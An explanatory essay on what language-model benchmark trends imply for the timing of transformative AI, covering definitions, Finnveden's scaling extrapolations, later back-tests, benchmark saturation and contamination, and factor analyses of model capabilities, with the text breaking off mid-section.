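# What benchmark trends in language models imply for the timing of transformative AI: general intelligence and the automation of useful work

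## The two questions and what each assumes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the evidence forecasters use to estimate when it will arrive comes from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Newer models score higher on standard tests than older ones, often by a fairly regular amount. To estimate a date by extending this trend, a forecaster has to decide what the trend must reach. In 2020, the researcher Lukas Finnveden distinguished two possibilities: a single system that is generally more intelligent than people, and AI that takes over useful work task by task.

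### Language models, training and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a program built from many simple connected units. The connections have adjustable strengths, which researchers call parameters. The model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

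Developers measure progress by the loss, which is lower for better models. If a model gave the true next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and developers report the average over text held back from training. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the true token a probability of about one in nine (as a geometric mean). The text includes translations, worked sums and arguments, and a network cannot predict those well without learning much of what it takes to produce them.

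Further training comes afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes several kinds, of which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards matters most here. The model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. In mathematics the program can compare the answer with a known one, and in coding it can run the model's code against a set of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0, and the training procedure makes high-reward responses more probable. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which calls the method the standard one after pre-training, writes the quantity to maximise as

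J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y is a response that the model produces to a problem drawn from a dataset, and R(y) is the reward. Since R is always 1 or 0, J is just the model's average rate of correct answers. The method needs a checker, and a lot of useful work has none. No program can quickly determine whether a business strategy was wise.

Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data and computation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as these inputs grow. The company's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, was largely a much bigger version of GPT-2. Since January 2025, however, gains have come less from size alone and increasingly from further training after the first stage and from letting models spend more computation on intermediate reasoning before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report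 2026*. A forecaster who extends a trend from 2020 is therefore extending it across a change in what developers scale.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In one question from a benchmark of GPT-3's time, the model must choose whether to find something lost on a carpet by putting a solid seal or a hair net on the end of a vacuum cleaner. The score is the percentage of such questions the model gets right. Newer benchmarks include whole programming jobs but work the same way. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, which they call saturation. By late 2025, leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of undergraduate-level exam questions.

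### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

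This is a higher bar than readers tend to assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) judged that AI's effects on business fell far short of Karnofsky's standard, as did even mass surveillance that could help authoritarian governments suppress dissent permanently.

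Since a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative under it if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
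- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

He pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. The condition about jobs refers to the tasks of 2016, so the target stays fixed as the economy changes.

Finnveden offered a shorter working definition of transformative AI in the comments under his post. He thought it an open question which technologies would be transformative, but suggested that a good candidate was AI that can do the vast majority of economically important tasks for less than a human would cost. This definition is easier to relate to benchmarks because it is based on tasks and costs rather than history. It is also stricter than Karnofsky's condition about jobs, for which doing work that accounts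 for half of all wages is enough.

The choice of definition can move the date by years, because firms can take a long time to adopt what AI can already do. Karnofsky's rough definition concerns AI's effect on the world, whereas Finnveden's, like most of Karnofsky's detailed one, concerns what AI is able to do. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy's forecast required the full impact to be more or less locked in by the stated year, but not to have happened by then.

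Transformative AI is distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI, in the wording Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in nearly every field that matters. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate has taken place, explains that these two terms refer to what an AI can do, while transformative AI refers to the effects it has.

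An AI system could be transformative without being AGI. Suppose it can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, but it cannot run a household, negotiate a contract or teach a class of children. It is neither AGI nor a superintelligence, because there are many intellectual tasks it cannot do. Karnofsky gave an example of this kind and wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover it, partly because he saw many possible paths to transformative AI that do not require machines to replicate most of what human brains do. Conversely, a machine that matched people at every intellectual task but cost a thousand times their wages would be AGI, but might change very little.

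### One general model or many services

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used GPT-3's benchmark scores to project how much more scaling would bring them close to the maximum. He then asked two questions about what such scores would imply for transformative AI. The first was whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would be "generally more intelligent than humans across a vast range of domains" and, if not, what language models' performance implies about when such an AI will come. The second was whether a scaled-up GPT-3 could perform economically useful tasks, and which concrete jobs it could automate or assist with.

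He kept both because they suit different pictures of how AI changes the world. If society changes once developers have a single, generally intelligent model that they can deploy almost anywhere, general intelligence is the thing to watch for. If it changes as specialised systems automate one task after another, a forecaster can learn more by asking which tasks are within reach. These pictures lead to two views of when transformative AI will arrive, the general-intelligence view and the task-automation view.

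For the second picture, Finnveden pointed to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model of AI's future. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what AI developers actually produce, which is systems that perform tasks for somebody. Drexler called these systems services. Many earlier writers had instead imagined advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler's main example of a service is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still do nothing except translate text.

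In CAIS, generality comes from the whole collection of services, especially the service of developing new ones. When a customer wants something that no existing system does, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, others suggest a design, build it and test it, and others monitor the product in use and upgrade it. If that process can supply a system for nearly any task, the collection is as capable as a general intelligence, though no single part is one. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler remarked that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

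Drexler also argued that progress would speed up without any self-improving agent. If advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate all human tasks, they will also make it possible to automate the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, since those are human tasks. Each step in automating research makes the following ones quicker. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that every human task can be automated, and it gives no dates.

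Language models have made the two pictures harder to tell apart. Finnveden remarked in 2020 that scaling up one model trained on everything did not fit well with his impression of CAIS. Since then, developers have mostly built general models and adapted them to particular jobs through further training, instructions and surrounding software, so the same model may translate for one customer and write code for another. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to which picture is right. The two views still differ over whether the date is set by a single system surpassing people across most domains or by AI taking over enough work, however unevenly its abilities are spread.

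### The two arguments

The argument from general intelligence runs as follows.

1. Benchmark scores rise predictably as developers scale up language models.
2. The scores reflect an ability that carries over to tasks nobody has tested.
3. That ability will pass the human level in most domains, long and loosely specified work included.
4. A system with such an ability would soon transform society.

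Forecasters can check the premise about predictable scores by waiting for the next models, but the premise about untested tasks is harder to check. People assume that a machine must answer a benchmark question with the same reasoning they would use. Finnveden warned that models often beat benchmarks surprisingly fast by exploiting statistical regularities that nobody had noticed in the questions, so a model specially trained for one benchmark would not have impressed him much by reaching human performance on it. He would have been more impressed by a single model that reached human performance on almost all of them after seeing at most 100 examples from each, because so few examples leave little opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks.

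Even that would not establish the premise about passing the human level. None of the benchmarks used to test GPT-3 measures the limits of human ability, so a perfect score could not directly show superhuman ability. Finnveden thinks it would also reveal little about forming long-term plans or producing new scientific ideas. To extend his analysis from short questions to longer work, he used a forecasting model from Ajeya Cotra in which the length of a task affects how much training it needs. The word "soon" in the last premise matters a good deal, because a general system still needs customers, computing capacity and permission to operate.

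The argument from task automation has different weak points.

1. Useful work divides into tasks on which people can test a model.
2. Success on the tests carries over to real work, at acceptable reliability and cost.
3. The automated tasks add up to a transformation, or automating AI research is enough by itself.

Finnveden's examples of work that divides well were customer service, personal assistance and research assistance (which includes copy-editing, finding citations and summarising papers). Other jobs divide less neatly. It is easy to test whether a model can summarise a press release, but much harder to test whether it can identify which source a journalist should trust, or what to promise that source in return for an interview.

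When transformative AI arrives depends directly on how far success on tests carries over to real work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes a "messiness tax": models do better on well-specified tasks with a clear measure of success than on real work, where the instructions, context and standard of success are less tidy. Its author was sure that the tax lowers performance but not convinced that it slows improvement. Suppose that the length of tasks models can complete in tests doubles every seven months, and that in real work they can handle only tasks one-eighth as long. If the length doubles just as fast in real work, real work lags the tests by a constant 21 months, the time three doublings take. If it doubles every 14 months instead, the lag keeps growing, and a date predicted from test scores becomes more wrong the further away it is.

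The final premise allows two routes to transformative AI. In the broad one, automation spreads through the economy until it covers most of what people are paid for. Finnveden did not think that a model with near-perfect scores on the 2020 benchmarks could automate that much, although he expected it to be more than capable of the assistant work in his examples. In the narrow route, which Drexler's argument describes, AI takes over the work of improving AI. This requires automating far fewer kinds of task, but they include some of the hardest to specify in advance, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

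People who agree about every benchmark score can still get different dates from the two arguments. An affordable system that surpassed people in most domains could also do most economically important tasks, so reaching the general-intelligence view's milestone would also provide the capability that the task-automation view requires. But a system could have that capability without reaching the general-intelligence milestone. As Finnveden observed, there is no good reason to expect neural networks to reach the human level at every task at the same time, and they will probably remain below it at some tasks well after they have become transformative.

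## Extending a benchmark trend

Forecasting from a benchmark trend requires estimates of how well future models will predict text, what they will score as a result, and what they will cost to train. Finnveden made all three estimates in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. His forecast is worth following in detail because he stated his assumptions and later checked the results against models that did not exist when he started.

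### From scores to a training budget

OpenAI trained eight models for its GPT-3 paper, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and reported how each did on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden used the few-shot scores, where the prompt includes some solved examples before the question.

A raw percentage means different things on different tests. Someone who guesses will get half of all yes-or-no questions right, but almost none that ask for a name or a date. Finnveden therefore rescaled every score:

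normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options. If the maximum achievable score is 95%, a model that gets 60% right has a normalised score of 50%, because it is halfway between chance and the maximum. He partly guessed the maximum scores. Where he had a figure for human performance, he set the maximum about five points above it, and for translation he chose a number more or less arbitrarily.

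He then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, about twice as many as the typical category, and its scores rose sharply in the largest models. A plain average over benchmarks therefore made overall progress seem to accelerate. When he averaged over categories instead, the acceleration was much weaker.

Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more text than the small ones needed, so the small models were unusually good for their size. A line fitted to scores against size would therefore have understated the benefit of scaling up. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, even if one is large and trained on little text while the other is small and trained on a lot. He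 used the logarithm of the loss because each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by roughly the same proportion, so equal distances along the axis correspond to equal multiples of computation.

Through these points he drew both straight lines and S-shaped curves. An S-curve makes sense for a score with a floor and a ceiling: a model starts at chance, improves quickly as it picks up useful patterns, and slows down as only the hardest or most ambiguous questions remain. He used the logistic function,

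s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where s is the normalised score, x is the logarithm of the loss with its sign reversed, and a and b are constants that he fitted to the data. It is steepest at 50%.

The choice of curve strongly affects the forecast. Suppose a model scores 60% and is gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in computation. On a straight line, it reaches 95% after three and a half tenfold increases. On an S-curve with the same slope at 60%, it needs about six, which means several hundred times as much computation. Noisy data from before the S-curve flattens are not enough to tell which curve is right. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since the data still looked quite straight.

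The last step was to convert loss into resources. OpenAI's researchers had fitted a scaling law that gives the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

where N_c, D_c and the two exponents are constants. Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, and Finnveden looked for the cheapest. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6ND in total. Minimising 6ND for a given loss, he obtained

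N = 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D = 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71.

For a loss of 1.5, 1.5^13.2 is about 211 and 1.5^9.71 is about 51, so the model needs roughly 6.4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 8.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training it takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3 took. The text would use nearly all of Common Crawl, then the largest public collection, which held a little over 10¹² tokens. Multiplying the two formulas gives computation that grows as 1/L^22.9, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about a tenth.

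### What the 2020 curves implied

GPT-3's scores were about what one would expect from extrapolating the smaller models' results. Finnveden concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to produce a sudden jump across a wide range of tasks, and that the trend was unlikely to stop suddenly.

He estimated that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five to six orders of magnitude would be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software would lower the cost, and a shortage of data might raise it. Allowing for both, he lowered his estimate to $10–100 billion, and then to $1–10 billion if hardware kept getting cheaper for another five to ten years.

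Once running costs had fallen tenfold, such a model would do the assistant work in his examples for less than a cent per word, but he did not expect it to automate most of the economy. The curves approached their ceiling at about the median number of parameters for transformative AI in Cotra's model, and he counted this as some evidence for her estimate.

Three kinds of test did not fit the pattern. On arithmetic and on unscrambling the letters of words, small models got almost nothing right and the largest ones improved abruptly. Finnveden argued that these are narrow tasks with a trick to them, and that a model that has learned the trick can apply it every time. A commenter suggested that the trick was learning how tokens are spelled, since GPT-3 received numbers and words in chunks rather than as separate digits and letters. If so, the jump had more to do with how OpenAI fed text to the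 model than with arithmetic. Under either explanation, if the tasks that would transform society are similarly narrow, a smooth average across benchmarks gives little warning that models will soon be able to do them.

The third exception was ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference), in which a model reads a short description and judges whether a statement agrees with it. For example, the description might explain that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the statement might claim that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. Its creators built ANLI over three rounds, each time training a model on the questions from earlier rounds and paying people to write new ones that fooled it. Even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to rise above chance. Finnveden drew no extrapolation for ANLI, and no straight lines for arithmetic or unscrambling.

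### How later models scored

Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) gives a first check of the extrapolation, using Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. PaLM's average performance across categories falls right on the S-curves Finnveden had fitted to GPT-3 alone. But PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and worse on answering questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Performance on ANLI improved a lot, as an S-curve that has just started to rise would suggest.

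He attached little importance to the match because his weighting of the categories was arbitrary. PaLM also came out two years after GPT-3, and its developers reported better training methods. If those methods helped, PaLM should have scored a little above the trend based on computation alone, rather than on it.

By then DeepMind had replaced the scaling law he relied on. Its researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Their formula is

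L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant is the loss that scaling cannot remove. DeepMind measured loss on different text with different tokens, so these values are not comparable with the 1.5 in the example above. For GPT-3, the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens would have used the same computation and cut the avoidable loss from 0.31 to 0.27. Under the new law, the ideal amount of text grows in proportion to the size of the model, rather than more slowly as under the old law.

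This moved the benchmark forecast to an earlier date, since developers could reach any given score with less computation. Forecasts like Cotra's that start from a required number of parameters moved later, because a model of that size now needed more training text.

In 2023, in the third post of the *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series, Finnveden redrew his graphs using the Chinchilla law and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 showed much the same pattern as PaLM. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the twenty-odd benchmarks he tracked. GPT-4 beat the prediction on grade-school science questions, matched it on a test of common sense about everyday events, and fell short of it on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading passages that require arithmetic. Its average was again on trend. Finnveden would have expected slightly better, given three years of improvements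 in training.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Finnveden took PaLM 2's size from a press leak, because Google had not disclosed it, and GPT-4's computation from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. An error in either figure would shift that model's point sideways on his graph. In 2020 he also overestimated the distance to the ceiling for at least some tests. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 60 times as much computation as GPT-3, which is less than two orders of magnitude, yet he already described the four benchmarks as almost saturated.

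We can no longer learn much about progress from those tests. In 2022 Finnveden recommended moving to harder ones such as MMLU, which is now saturated as well. His economic judgement has held up better than his estimate of the distance, because models came close to the ceiling on many of the 2020 tests and the economy did not transform.

### How predictable scores are

A few later models falling near a curve do not prove much, because the curve could have been drawn in so many ways. In a back-test, a forecaster hides the results of the larger models, fits a curve to the results of the smaller ones, and measures how far its predictions miss the hidden results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes such a test on models of 36 sizes from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of computation. Like Finnveden, the researchers used a scaling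 law to estimate loss from model size and data, and fitted S-curves to predict scores from loss.

When extrapolated one order of magnitude, their curves missed the overall score on large collections of tasks by an average of six percentage points, and the error grew with longer extrapolations. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The curves came within ten points on more than half of them but were far off on some, especially multiple-choice ones. The method also needs scores that have already begun to rise, because chance-level scores give little information about when improvement will start.

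Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because sudden jumps on single tasks tend to happen at different times. If each of a hundred tasks goes from complete failure to complete success at its own level of computation, the average rises steadily, even though nobody looking at one task would see its jump coming. This helps a forecaster who takes the general-intelligence view more than one who takes the task-automation view, because someone who wants to know when AI will be able to audit a company's accounts needs the curve for that task.

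Newer evidence makes performance on single tasks look harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found predictable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or even fell as the models improved at predicting text. Small changes in set-up could also change the result. For one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which training dataset looked better.

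Some of this irregularity may come from the small size of the models used in such experiments. In one of the two sets of models that Lourie and colleagues compared, the largest had a billion parameters. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in that set, but they did in the other, which covered a wider range of loss. The result is therefore strong evidence against using small experiments to predict a particular ability, but weaker evidence against extending an average over leading models.

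Another response is to use a more flexible curve. Simple power laws have no inflection points, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out, whereas many real curves start flat and only later begin to improve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly together. With one break, their formula is

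y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f),

where y is a measure of error, x is scale and a is the limit that y approaches. Well below the break at x = d, the distance to the limit shrinks with exponent c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how sharp the change is. Such curves can follow the late, sudden improvement in arithmetic, and Caballero and colleagues found that they extrapolated considerably better than the alternatives.

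However, a forecaster can only fit a break that has left some trace in the data. When a commenter urged Finnveden to use this method, he replied that his points were too noisy, though he thought it might make sense to fit only the scores above 50%. That would treat the speed at which models leave chance level as irrelevant to how fast they will approach the ceiling. His S-curves link the two speeds, since a logistic curve is symmetrical.

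Researchers have since made short-range predictions more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measurements that change more smoothly than the score and fits a power law to them early in a training run. Its pre-training forecasts extended to about four times the computation of the last checkpoint used. Both methods help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but a factor of four is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and Finnveden extrapolated over five or six.

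The largest recent study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), examines what score developers can get from a given amount of pre-training computation after further training. The researchers collected about 7,000 models and estimated, for each level of computation, the score that only the top 2% exceeded. These near-best scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of computation. The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Difficult mathematics was the main exception, as newer models kept exceeding the curve.

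That is good evidence for a stable relationship between computation and many scores, but it doesn't extend to much larger models, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared the periods only over the range of computation that both covered. The premise that scores rise predictably with scale is therefore well supported for averages about one order of magnitude ahead. It is often false for single tasks, and a forecast across five orders of magnitude depends on the assumption that no new break appears in the trend.

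### Saturation, contamination and filtering

Even a perfectly predictable score stops being useful near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²).

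When the gap is small relative to the noise, the index is close to 1. The figure of 29 depends heavily on how they calculate the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 questions, their method gives an index of 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. Using 1,000 itself in the calculation gives 0.13, which they class as low. When they checked the effect of this change, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class but their order hardly moved, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

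Benchmarks that were older or had fewer questions were somewhat more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret. The index also cannot distinguish a solved test from one on which all the best models are stuck at a similar level, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new kind of model can end stagnation.

A plateau may also come from faults in the test. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% will then predict progress that the test cannot record.

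Contamination raises benchmark scores. If benchmark questions or close copies of them are in a model's training text, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Since newer models train on more recent and larger collections of text, contamination can look like rising ability.

One way to look for contamination is to compare results on an old test with results on a new one. Zhang and colleagues used questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The questions became public in February 2025, so models released earlier cannot have trained on them. If later models had memorised the answers, they should do better on AIME than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15). This result does not rule out a modest effect, or contamination of the older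 test, which could have affected every model in the comparison. Developers can also train on problems that closely resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions, which this comparison does not address.

Benchmark makers often remove the questions that current models can answer, to keep their tests difficult. Finnveden noted that many of the 2020 tests had been filtered this way, which distorts trends. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set correctly and the makers keep only the other 30%. That model will score zero on the new test. A second model of the same ability will get some of the remaining questions right because it makes different mistakes, so a plot of the two scores will show an improvement even though the models are equally able.

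Repeated filtering can also make AI seem further from being useful than it is. Finnveden worried that benchmarks would gradually fill with odd cases that models get wrong but that rarely matter in practice. Models could then keep scoring low long after they had become good at ordinary work.

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers replace it, and forecasters have to connect the old scores to the new. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. A gain of 1 percentage point on MMLU went with a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the scores to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the ratio was 0.98. The estimated rate of progress from one benchmark to the next therefore depends on the scale the forecaster picks. Six models are also too few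 to measure the ratio well. Costa calculated that detecting a 10% departure from equal gains would take about 23 models.

### From scale to dates

Finnveden's curves give an amount of computation. Turning that into a year requires assumptions about spending, hardware prices and improvements in training methods, and these assumptions can affect the year more than the curves do.

The time his five orders of magnitude would take depends heavily on spending. Over the 12 years before he wrote, the computation a dollar buys had increased only tenfold, and Cotra expected the next tenfold gain to take eight or nine years. At her rate, five orders of magnitude would have taken more than 40 years if spending and methods had stood still. But companies spent far more, and computation rose about 60-fold in the less than three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that pace, five orders of magnitude take about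 eight years. Both calculations use the same benchmark data. Spending cannot grow this fast indefinitely, because each further order of magnitude costs ten times as much unless hardware gets cheaper.

Better methods further weaken the link between scale and benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated the near-best score of models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their 2022–2026 data. It rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. A trend in model size would predict no change, because these models are all the same size. Part of the gain may come from training small models on more text, which uses more computation at the same size. But the mathematics scores also rose more than the computation trend predicted, which suggests that training methods improved too. A forecast based on scale alone would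 therefore have dated the mathematics gains much too late.

Forecasters often lack training computation figures for the newest models. Costa looked at 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the model, and found no public estimate of training computation for 19 of them, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. The sample is incomplete, but it suggests that outsiders could not now repeat Finnveden's exercise on most of the leading models.

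Forecasters can plot benchmark scores against models' release dates. This captures the combined effect of spending, hardware and better methods without measuring any of them, and extending the trend gives a date directly. It also assumes that their combined pace will continue, even though the contribution of each may change. A company that can't afford larger training runs might stay on the trend for a while through better methods, and the graph would show nothing unusual until those gains ran out too. Since a single benchmark may be useful for only a few years, a long trend also has to combine many tests on one scale, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does.

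## Whether many test scores reflect one general ability

Combining many tests on one scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The argument from general intelligence also assumes that a single ability causes this correlation and that the ability carries over to tasks nobody has tested. But scores could correlate just because wealthy companies improve their models at everything at once, and an ability that helps with every existing test might be of little use in untested work such as negotiation.

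### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at arithmetic and at completing visual patterns. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, known as *g*, lies behind this. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where g is the person's general ability and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. Both x and g are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The constant λᵢ, called the loading, is then the correlation between the test and g. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and g accounts for 64% of the variance in each.

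Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers use factor analysis to estimate the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

A large general factor can appear even when no single ability causes the scores. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test draws equally on a random 80 of them. Any two tests share about 64 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.8 (64/80). An analyst would find a strong general factor even though being good at one skill does not predict being good at another.

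### What factor analyses of language models find

Researchers apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person who has taken a set of tests. The early results disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement as a sign that such studies do not yet meet the conditions for reliable factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most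 of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people.

Newer studies with larger or more recent samples mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%, but it covered only 19 models and five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

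Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of tests and got a lower figure, with the first component capturing about half the variance. The component's weights are all positive and fairly similar. The researchers had to fill in many missing scores using results from similar models. The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because the methods differ and a few similar tests will naturally agree more than a varied collection, but the studies do support the claim that scores correlate.

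Models' scores also correlate across subjects. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models had a separate ability for each subject, the gap between those two figures should be much larger.

These figures partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the two are hardly correlated. Similarly, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark whose results span a long period will show higher correlations. A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of each other, but there are far fewer of those.

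The second component in Epoch's analysis was only borderline significant, but it is easy to interpret. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It probably reflects the priorities of Claude's developer, Anthropic, which has concentrated on agentic programming.

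### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*). The method is useful when models have taken different tests, but it adds little when they have all answered the same questions. On one dataset, Truong and colleagues found that estimated ability correlated at 0.99 with the plain average score and gave the same ranking.

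Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. They modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

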